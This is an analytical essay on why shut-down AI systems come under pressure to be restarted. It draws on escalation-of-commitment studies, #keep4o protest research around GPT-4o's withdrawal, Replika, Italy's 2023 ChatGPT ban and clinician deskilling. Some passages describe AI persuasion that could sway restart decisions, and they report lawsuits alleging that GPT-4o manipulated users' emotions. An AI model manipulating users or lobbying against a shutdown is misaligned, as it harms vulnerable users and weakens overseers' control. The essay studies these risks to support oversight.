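The measure of commitment is the amount that goes to the division chosen in the first round. Staw found that people who had made that choice themselves gave the division more, by about half a standard deviation (0.49), and gave especially large amounts when the choice had turned out badly. Who made the first choice should be irrelevant by then, since the $10 million is gone and both groups see the same accounts.

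The usual explanation for why people put more into a failing project is self-justification. The failure threatens their confidence in their own judgment, so they invest more in the hope of proving they were right. Similarly, a hospital director who championed an AI diagnostic tool that was withdrawn after errors might want it back partly because its return would vindicate the purchase.

### How well the finding has held up

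The replications are mixed. Dhanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online and describe the result as partial support. The average amounts given to the division chosen in the first round, out of $20 million, were:

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen division recovered | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Chosen division sank further | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

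People did give more to a division they had picked themselves. The difference averaged about $1.9 million over both rows, or 0.4 standard deviations, which is close to Staw's figure. But Staw's explanation implies a larger difference after a failure, when there is something to justify, and here it was larger after a success. Even the people who had chosen the failing division gave it less than half of the money, so on average they were moving away from their mistake, though more slowly than people who had not made it.

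Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into whichever division was doing better. Their sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. Staw asked the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it, but Białek and colleagues left this out because they thought it muddied the comparison. This difference may matter, because defending a choice in writing could help create the commitment. If it does, an official who has signed a long memo in favour of an AI system would be a worse judge of whether to restart it than one who merely approved it.

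Earlier attempts also had mixed results. Białek and colleagues list one that found escalation in simulated management decisions, one that did not find it in marketing, and one that found it among German but not Chinese participants.

The evidence about money already spent, or sunk cost, looks stronger. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis to compare the causes of escalation that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* cites a review of over 160 studies that found strong evidence linking money and time already spent to more escalation. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 laboratory experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger when the failing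 project involved information technology. That result bears directly on restarting an AI system, which is an information technology project, though the experiments were about finishing projects, not reviving a system stopped for safety reasons.

These effects may be smaller than the studies suggest. Pooled results include any biases in the original studies, possibly including bias from journals preferring positive findings. Most of the studies also asked people what they would do in a made-up story. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same participants showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios but the reverse effect in a task that measured their behaviour.

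They also cite a finding that some doctors continued an unsuccessful treatment that they would not have been willing to start for another patient with identical symptoms. An organisation deciding whether to restart an AI system could similarly ask whether it would adopt the system today, knowing about the fault, if it had never used it before.

### Giving the decision to somebody else

If people escalate to justify their own choices, handing the next decision to someone who did not make the first one should help. *Vicarious entrapment* cites three earlier studies, including Staw's experiment, as evidence that removing personal responsibility reduces escalation. *The Effects Of Leadership Change On Team Escalation Of Commitment* (2018) reports two studies in which a new leader helped teams abandon outdated plans.

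But the remedy has a limit. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, argue that responsibility matters only because people tend to like what they have chosen. In their two experiments, participants who had not made the first decision but favoured it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. After controlling for preference, the researchers found no further effect of responsibility. This would also explain why Dhanda's participants favoured their own choice even when it had succeeded and they had nothing to justify.

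Replacing the person who bought an AI system with a colleague who likes it just as much may achieve nothing. A newcomer may also feel bound by other people's spending. Białek and colleagues mention an experiment in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if somebody else had put time, effort and money into making it. A reviewer's opinion of the system and any stake in it probably matter more than whether they bought it.

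These remedies have not replicated well. According to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, a 2022 study of whether changing who is responsible reduces escalation had mixed results. Another remedy is to hold people accountable for how they decide or for the outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* reports that a 2021 replication failed to reproduce the original effects of this accountability, although its first experiment followed the original materials as closely as possible.

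Applying these findings to shutdowns also requires asking which decision a person is committed to, a question that did not arise in the investment experiments. An executive who bought the system can defend that choice by restarting it. But the regulator who ordered the shutdown has also made a choice, which may look like the failing one as the costs of the shutdown mount. If Staw was right, that regulator will hold to it more firmly than a successor would. Escalation could therefore help keep a system off, possibly for too long after engineers have fixed the fault.

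Always giving the restart decision to a new person would then exclude the system's main supporter in one case and the shutdown's main defender in another. It makes more sense to exclude people who chose or built the system, and to require whoever decides, including the person who ordered the shutdown, to test the system against a restart condition written beforehand.

### Could one AI system argue for another's return?

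A system that is off can't plead like the iCat, but other AI systems may be running while people discuss whether to restart it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four preregistered experiments (the researchers publicly fixed their plans in advance) with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. They were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

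The effect extended to behaviour that cost people money. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

Such systems could also help to end a shutdown, but this is an inference, since the experiments did not test arguments about whether to restart an AI system. The running system would not need any loyalty to the one that is off. A company with a suspended product could instruct a chatbot to tell every customer, journalist and official who asked why the product should return. An official might also ask a chatbot for advice on the decision and get a long, fluent answer that leaned one way.

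The effect would probably be smaller in a real restart decision. An official who has worked on a case for months and can consult lawyers and colleagues is harder to persuade than a stranger in a single text conversation. People defending the shutdown can also use the same tools.

The two sides might not gain equally from them, though. The researchers found converging evidence that the AI's advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. People who want a system back can usually supply plenty, such as lost revenue, delayed work and the stories of individual users, whereas those defending the shutdown are pointing to harm that has not happened. After coaching, expert humans could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length. To limit this advantage, a body that reviews shutdowns could restrict the length of submissions and give itself time to read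 them.

### An experiment on keeping a system off

None of these experiments required anyone to keep a machine off. Bartneck's participants turned the dial and left the room to fill in a questionnaire. Horstmann's experimenter came back after a couple of minutes. Staw's participants dealt with five years of losses, but only on paper. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* points out that most research on escalation examines a single decision, and *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no experiments on personal responsibility have had real consequences for the participants.

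An experiment on reactivation resistance would need time and real stakes. Researchers could hire small teams to do work such as translating documents or answering customers' questions, and give each team an AI tool for a month so that its members came to rely on it. The researchers would then announce a fault in the tool that harms someone outside the team. For example, each hour of use might carry a small chance of cancelling a donation to charity, so that the harm was real but limited. The researchers would switch the tool off and put one member of each team in charge of the switch for six weeks, while the team kept working for pay that depended on its output.

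The researchers could then vary the conditions at random between teams:

| What varies | Half the teams | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Clients and teammates keep asking for the tool back | Nobody asks |
| Who holds the switch | The member who chose the tool | A newcomer who has never used it |
| Restart condition | A written test, fixed before the shutdown | A promise to review the matter |
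| Substitute | A slower tool without the fault | No tool |
| The fault | Engineers repair it in the third week and publish the evidence | It remains |

The last row is essential because without it, a team that never restarted anything would get a perfect score. The best switch-holders would restart a repaired tool soon after evidence of the repair appeared and leave a faulty one off. The researchers should record the day of any restart, any exemptions, such as letting one teammate use the tool for an urgent job, and any use of outside tools with the same fault.

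Such a study would be expensive but feasible. If 30% of teams restarted a faulty tool without pressure and 50% did under pressure, the study would need about 93 teams in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. If pressure had as large an effect as Nao's objection, about 27 in each would be enough. These numbers cover only teams whose tool was still faulty, so the full study would need about twice as many. Since each condition divides the whole sample in half, the same teams could be used for every comparison, but showing how the conditions combine would take many more.

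Even if the teams kept the faulty tool off, the pressure to restart would probably be greater in real cases. A team that loses some pay for six weeks has less reason to restart a tool than a company that is losing its main product, and people who know that researchers are watching may behave more carefully than usual. If many of the teams still switched the tool back on, it would be hard to argue that organisations with far more at stake would keep their systems off.

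## User studies: attachment to withdrawn chatbots

Laboratory participants knew their robots for only a few minutes before they had to switch them off, but by August 2025 some people had talked to GPT-4o almost daily for more than a year. Over the next six months, OpenAI withdrew the model twice. It reversed its decision within a day the first time but kept to it the second. Several researchers collected what users wrote about losing the model, and their studies examine in detail how attachment becomes pressure for a restart.

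### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest run of any model after the original one, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025 with almost no warning. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that when Sam Altman restored it for paying subscribers, he said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). He also promised ample notice of any later retirement, according to Nairametrics (*OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13*, 2026).

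Subscribers only partly regained GPT-4o. In late September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the app could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A new petition demanded that OpenAI stop passing off other models as GPT-4o. 量子位 reports that Turley defended the switching as a safety measure and that OpenAI continued it. This was in effect a partial shutdown. People could still use GPT-4o to write a poem, but OpenAI could withdraw it from the conversations where attachment probably mattered most.

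On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had responded to GPT-4o's admirers by adding settings for warmth and enthusiasm to newer models. It said it had brought GPT-4o back in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's style. Protests resumed, but OpenAI withdrew the model on schedule. Two weeks later, more than thirty people held a vigil outside the company's San Francisco headquarters with placards and hundreds of paper cranes.

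Some users kept access to GPT-4o even then. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* exempts some organisations until April, and two of the company's developer pages, *Deprecations* and a later list, set separate dates for software that uses the model.

| Who could still use GPT-4o | Closing date |
|---|---|
| Subscribers choosing it in ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| Developers using "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version closest to the one in the app | 17 February 2026 |
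| Business and education customers, inside custom chatbots they had built | 3 April 2026 |
| Developers using the original version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| Developers using the versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

Developers got more warning than subscribers. In November 2025, OpenAI told developers that "chatgpt-4o-latest" would close three months later. A spokesperson said that this applied only to developers and that OpenAI had announced no schedule for ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. About ten weeks later, subscribers learned that they had 15 days. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice of the January 2027 closure, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI also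 invites developers to ask about dedicated capacity after a closing date, so a customer willing to pay might keep an old model running for longer.

The campaigners gradually asked for less. They had wanted the model back in the app, but by February 2026 some were asking OpenAI to release the model's weights so that other people could preserve and study it. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group made the same demand for the March 2025 version and asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete it. On 7 October a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish only the finished model, without the training data or methods. That month, a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while the February petition for the weights had 472. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded to any of these requests.

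Releasing GPT-4o's weights would be a far bigger step than making the model selectable again, because OpenAI could never withdraw it afterwards. The coalition argued that release would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in 2024. Those ratings don't cover emotional harm, which families suing OpenAI have alleged. A promise to preserve the weights privately, as Anthropic has made for its own released models, would keep a restart possible without giving anyone a right to it.

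### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed the 1,482 English posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two coders marked every post against ten categories, such as treating the model as a companion or relying on it for work. About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, 13% expressed practical dependence, and 6.3% expressed both. Nearly half of the posts about practical dependence also expressed attachment, which suggests that the professional and psychological pressures for a restart often come from the same people.

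The 27% figure depends on which posts Lai counted. A looser category, for posts that treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, covered 33% on its own. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the ten categories.

Many users did not think another model could replace theirs. One, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Lai uses this belief to explain why so few people in the movement talked about moving to a competitor. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation and complaining to it. Lai argues that people who believe their companion exists only inside one company's model can't take it to a competitor, so they can only press the company to reverse its decision.

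Lai also used word lists to sort posts by how they described the loss of choice. About 52% of the 31 posts with strongly coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. Expressions of grief were no more common in the coercive group. Lai reads this as a sign that taking away choice turned private disappointment into a campaign. But 31 posts is a very small sample, and saying that a company "forced" a change is already close to making a complaint about rights. The result gives companies a reason to try explaining their decisions and consulting users, but it can't show that doing so would have reduced the complaints.

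Attachment was more visible in Japanese posts than in English ones. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) gathered 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, mostly on X, and sorted them into six categories with an AI model as second coder. Attachment was the main theme in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. Many of the English posts were jokes and memes that fitted no category. Without the uncategorised posts in both languages, the figures are 91% and 56%, so humour explains only a little of the gap.

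Naito attributes the difference to culture, on the theory that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through relationships. Naito can't test that explanation with these posts, because the people who post about chatbots in Japan may differ from those who do so in English in age, how they use the model, or why they use X. Naito also concludes that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change a system. That is plausible, but the study covered two days and didn't measure whether anyone would accept a regulation, so it provides no evidence about when that period would end.

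The largest study covers both removals. Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, published between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, did the coding from Wu's written rules. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to code gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. These were the most common, and a post could have two:

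| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

Relationships narrowly rank first in this list, appearing in about 15% of all codable posts. Lai's figure for attachment in the first nine days was 27%, but the coding schemes differ too much to conclude that attachment had faded.

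Surprisingly, users called on OpenAI to restore or maintain access in only about a fifth of the codable posts. In slightly more, 22%, they wanted the company to explain itself, respond to users or accept responsibility. They asked for compensation or similar redress in fewer than 1%. If those proportions are roughly right, a company could keep the model off and still meet a good part of the demand by giving its reasons and answering questions about them. But the proportions may be wrong, because Wu has not yet published reliability checks for the coding of demands, only for the coding of reasons, which were done with one human coder and 200 posts.

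### People who did not post

A search for #keep4o finds posts by people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. Even if 99% of users had moved to GPT-5 without complaint, the search would have returned the same posts, and the percentages calculated from them would be the same. Lai's 27% therefore describes protest posts and can't be converted into a share of ChatGPT's users.

The share of posts expressing a view is not the share of protesters who hold it, because one person can write many posts. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, but the ten busiest wrote 28% of them, and one account wrote 79. Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. Lai also included posts from automated accounts. People write for an audience, as Lai points out, so a public post may express more grief or anger than its author feels.

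The bias could also go the other way, because someone who had fallen in love with a chatbot might be too embarrassed to say so on X, and a business that depended on the model would more likely call its account manager. A company's own records would be far more useful than any of these studies for estimating how much pressure a shutdown will create, because the records show how many people looked for the missing model, cancelled their subscriptions or settled into using the new one.

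### Replika's partial return

The companion app Replika had gone through a similar reversal in 2023. That February, its maker, Luka, stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play. Lai describes a case study in which users took the change as the death of their companion and felt that Luka had betrayed them.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied Replika users' attachment to the chatbot and their sense of loss after an update. According to the summary of this research in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), users were more satisfied with their relationship with the chatbot than with any human relationship, including close friendships, except those with close family. About 37% described their Replika as a partner. After the update, users reported loss, betrayal and emotional harm. These users had chosen an app that sells companionship,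 so the average ChatGPT user is probably less attached.

In March 2023 Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that only people who had joined before 1 February could have the earlier version back. In shutdown terms, this exempted the people with the longest histories on the app, who presumably included many of the most attached. Naito classes the original change as one of safety and content rules. If the worry was that sexual conversations might reach children, the exemption ignored it, because a joining date doesn't show a user's age. The exemption would have done little to hinder Luka if the company mainly wanted to sell new customers a different product.

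Users of another companion app, Soulmate, had less leverage because the service shut down. The communication researcher Jaime Banks found that some tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others grieved for a companion they thought had died with the app. Lai suggests that companies could offer archives or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model, so that people have an alternative to protesting. These options would probably reduce pressure after an ordinary retirement, but they need more care after a safety shutdown. If the companion's behavior was the hazard, a user who rebuilt it elsewhere would have privately restarted it.

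### Does use come before closeness?

Kim expected resistance to weaken with use, based on two surveys. He wrote that among 301 US adults, practical use of AI came before emotional closeness to it, and that among 234 Singaporean university students, habitual use predicted growing attachment.

The first survey could not have shown that. It was cross-sectional, meaning that each person answered only once, so it couldn't show whether heavy use or closeness came first. People might grow close to a chatbot because they use it a lot, or use it more because they feel close to it, or an anxious temperament could produce both.

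The student survey was better designed for this purpose because the same people answered twice. Researchers can compare students who felt equally close to AI the first time and check whether those who relied on it more as a substitute for human company felt closer the second time. They also test the reverse, whether students who felt closer to AI later relied on it more as a substitute. In Kim's original analysis, only the first relationship was statistically significant. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on substitution later scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on closeness.

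In August 2026, Kim withdrew the conclusion in a correction to his essay *Behaviour authors emotion* (2026). The two rounds of the survey were one week apart, not the two to four weeks he had reported, and he had given one coefficient the wrong sign. When he allowed for measurement error in the individual questions, the effect of substitution on later closeness fell by half, to 0.127, and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.148). The reverse effect was close to zero. He now writes that the evidence does not establish whether behaviour or emotion comes first. He also dropped a finding that people who see AI as humanlike become attached faster.

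Kim used data that two researchers at Singapore Management University, Kasturiratna and Hartanto, had collected to develop a questionnaire on attachment to AI. They made the data public, which is partly why such errors can come to light. Neither survey included questions about losing a system or being pressed to restart one. Kim's prediction that use weakens people's ability to keep a system off is still a reasonable hypothesis, but these surveys don't support it.

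In the American data, anxiety about being abandoned predicted emotional closeness to AI, though it explained less than 5% of the differences between people. Loneliness did not predict closeness. Other research suggests that the link between loneliness and chatbot use depends on how loneliness is measured. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported feeling lonelier on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found evidence for the opposite order, in which people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

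To connect attachment to restarts, researchers would have to survey users before and after a shutdown and record who protested, who left and who adapted. OpenAI's January 2026 notice left 15 days for the first round. A one-week gap between rounds, as in the student survey, would be too short, because a user's reaction in the first week without a model is a poor guide to whether they will still want it back in six months.

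### Why the second removal held

OpenAI could have restored GPT-4o about as easily in February 2026 as in August 2025 because it was still running the model for developers both times, although other circumstances had changed.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to subscribers | Almost none | 15 days |
| Replacement | GPT-5, new that day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable warmth |
| Use of GPT-4o | The default until that day | 0.1% of users a day |
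| OpenAI's response to protest | Reversal announced the next day | No reversal |

Wu found that #keep4o posts peaked higher around the February retirement than in August and stayed high for longer. This doesn't prove that more people were upset in February, because the hashtag was new in August and much of the anger then was on Reddit or under other labels. But a lack of complaints is unlikely to explain why OpenAI didn't reverse the February retirement.

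The two weeks' notice probably did little by itself. It should have answered the complaint that OpenAI had caught its users by surprise, and it gave people time to move their work. But posting rose quickly after the announcement, so the notice also gave campaigners time to organise. A longer notice period might have worked better, or it might have prolonged the campaign.

The drop in use is a more convincing explanation. In August OpenAI had taken away a model that most of its users saw every day. By January, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. That was still 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, but they were a small part of OpenAI's business. The figure understates how popular the model was among people who had access to it. The February petition for the weights objected that free users could not select GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept moving subscribers to GPT-5 unless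 they switched back by hand. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

OpenAI had therefore helped to produce the low usage that it gave as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. It may not have planned this. Altman had said in August that usage would decide how long the model stayed, and he never named a threshold. But restoring the model only to subscribers, who had to select it, turned its return into a slow withdrawal. A company that wants a shutdown to last could do the same on purpose, if the model is safe enough to leave running in the meantime.

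Better replacements presumably drew some of these users away, although the most attached never accepted them. They often complained that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each. An automated judge scored the 2,100 replies. The average empathy scores were almost identical, at 8.73 out of 10 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a small model from the next generation. A user with a year of shared jokes and memories might well notice a difference that wouldn't show up in ten scripted messages. A company may therefore match the old model on every quality it can measure and still fail to satisfy the people who miss it.

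The same tests are relevant to whether bringing GPT-4o back was safe. GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5-mini at recognising a crisis, with an average score of 8.41 against 9.20. When a child disclosed self-harm, it scored only 3.6 in the early part of the conversation, where the newer model never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice, and the overall safety scores did not differ reliably.

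OpenAI's resolve is the hardest factor to judge from outside, because the only sign of it is that the company did not give in. Lawsuits had given it new reasons to be firm. Families began suing in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Restoring the model again during those cases would have been awkward. But all these factors changed together, and two removals are too few to show how much each one contributed.

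OpenAI did not present either removal as an emergency safety measure. It did cite safety when it began switching emotional conversations away from GPT-4o in September, and it kept that restriction through a petition and months of complaints. This is mildly encouraging, but subscribers could still use GPT-4o for everything else, and a partial restriction is easier to defend than a complete one.

In an emergency, OpenAI could give users a serious reason for the shutdown, which it lacked in August 2025, and some would accept it. Otherwise the shutdown would look like the August one, with no notice, an untested replacement and a model that people were still using every day. OpenAI had six months to move users off GPT-4o before it closed the model for good, but after discovering a dangerous fault, it would have to keep the model off while users adjusted.

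## Natural experiments: work after an AI tool is taken away

The #keep4o posts record what people said about losing a model, but not how much less work they did without it. Comparing users of an AI tool with non-users can't settle that, because early adopters may be keener or more skilled than their colleagues. A sudden block takes the tool away from everyone in one place on the same day, while similar people elsewhere keep it. Economists call this a natural experiment because nobody arranged it for research.

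The usual method is to compare the change in output where the tool was blocked with the change where it wasn't. If Italian programmers' weekly output falls from 10 units to 9 while French output rises from 10 to 10.2, the estimated effect of a block in Italy is a loss of 1.2 units, assuming that Italian output would otherwise have followed the French trend. This measures how much people depended on the tool at that moment. It doesn't measure pressure for a restart, because a person may put up with losing a fifth of their output or sign a petition after losing none.

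### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after discovering a bug that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the company to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2023), the Garante found that OpenAI gave people no privacy notice and had no adequate legal basis for training its models on their data, and that ChatGPT's answers could contain inaccurate personal information. WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) also lists the lack of any system to keep children out as a ground for the order.

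OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking access from internet addresses in Italy. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that no press article had hinted at a ban, so few people could have prepared for one.

Pressure to reverse the decision began within days. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called ChatGPT a work tool for young people, companies and start-ups, and warned that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. EPICENTER's opinion piece *ChatGPT Vs Italy* reports that the Garante's president objected to "sacrificing rights and freedom in the name of the market".

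On 12 April, with its formal inquiry still open, the authority published its terms in a statement, Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet requirements on transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training, and the Garante would lift the order only once it had done so. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added age checks to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

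The shutdown therefore lasted four weeks despite a senior politician's objections, and ended on published conditions. The Garante had the authority to allow a restart and, unlike OpenAI with GPT-4o, lost no customers while the system was off. However, it set the conditions almost two weeks after the shutdown order rather than in advance. They also left at least one question open, because letting people object to the use of their data doesn't settle whether the earlier training was lawful.

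### Three estimates of programmers' lost output

Researchers have studied the block mainly through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it logs every change to public projects. They have reached conflicting results.

The first and most dramatic figure came three weeks into the block, when Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about half for two working days and then recovered. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Only about 2.4% of the programmers published a release on an average day, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity on the site did not detectably change.

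Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and found no significant change in overall output. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues then studied the whole four weeks in *Beyond Code* (2025) and found a moderate fall.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
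| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block covered | To 11 April | First four working days | All four weeks |
| Overall result | Releases halved for two days, among users with an organisation | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | Mixed | Output rose | Down 15.2% |

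Even in the 2024 paper, programmers became about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. But people with newer accounts became about two percentage points more likely to produce anything on a given day, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's faulty code had been wasting more of beginners' time than it saved, but they acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

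Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners, who had still not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. They argue that the earlier researchers looked at too short a period, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week, which includes the four days in the 2024 paper. The two teams also defined beginners differently, used different comparison countries and measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, code changes and requests to merge code. If a programmer made two changes instead of five, only the counts would show a loss. But when Kreitmeir and Raschky used counts, they got results similar to their main ones, so the disagreement remains.

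The 6.4% is an average over all the programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of the programmers had been using it, and only they were affected, they lost about 19% on average. ChatGPT was only four months old when the block began, so a programmer who has worked with AI for years would probably lose more.

### Getting round the block

Italian users could hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country, or with Tor, a free network that hides a user's address. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that on the first working day of the block, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index of search interest. The effect faded over the next three days, probably because people had found what they wanted. Use of Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9%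 over the week.

Each of these people who reached ChatGPT had restarted it for themselves. Some of the Italians in the data therefore still had the tool, which makes the estimates of lost output too low. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at the first week, when they thought few people would have a VPN. But searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day, so this check is weak.

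Evasion may also have helped the official shutdown last. The people who missed ChatGPT most could get it back, which left them less reason to complain. If so, a block that nobody could evade would produce more pressure than Italy's did.

People could also switch to other tools. GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion assistant, stayed available throughout. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Bonabi and colleagues conclude that few people switched. Its direction does match the prediction of the earlier cost model with substitutes.

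### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors reacted more strongly to the ban than one would expect from the programming data. Bertomeu and colleagues sorted listed Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or help with, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in the more exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse than shares in the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer firms suffered most. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, so the effect was mainly a shift in value between companies.

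Four weeks of lost work can't explain a 9% fall. If a company's shares are worth 15 times its yearly profit, losing all its profit for four weeks would reduce their value by about half a percent. Investors must have been reacting to something longer-lasting, perhaps the prospect of stricter rules on AI in Italy, or to news unrelated to the ban. Exposed firms' share prices also didn't rebound notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. A restart may therefore do little to reverse this kind of loss, though shareholders who expect it to help will still press for one.

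*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, focuses on financial analysts, who offer a cleaner comparison. An analyst in Milan and one in London may cover the same company and read the same news, but only the one in Milan lost ChatGPT. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than analysts elsewhere, and forecasts became less accurate. AI-text detection software also suggested that they used AI less, so the block did restrict some professionals even though VPNs could bypass it.

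### Doctors working without their AI

Losing a tool is worse if people have lost the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence of this deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

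Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. Because the centres were in a trial, the AI was on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

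| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the drop. If the drop is real, doctors working unaided would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the additional missed adenomas may mostly have been less dangerous.

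The most serious objection is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors examining different patients might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Detection was also lower than before on days when the AI was on, which fits a change in patients or workload, although that smaller drop could be chance.

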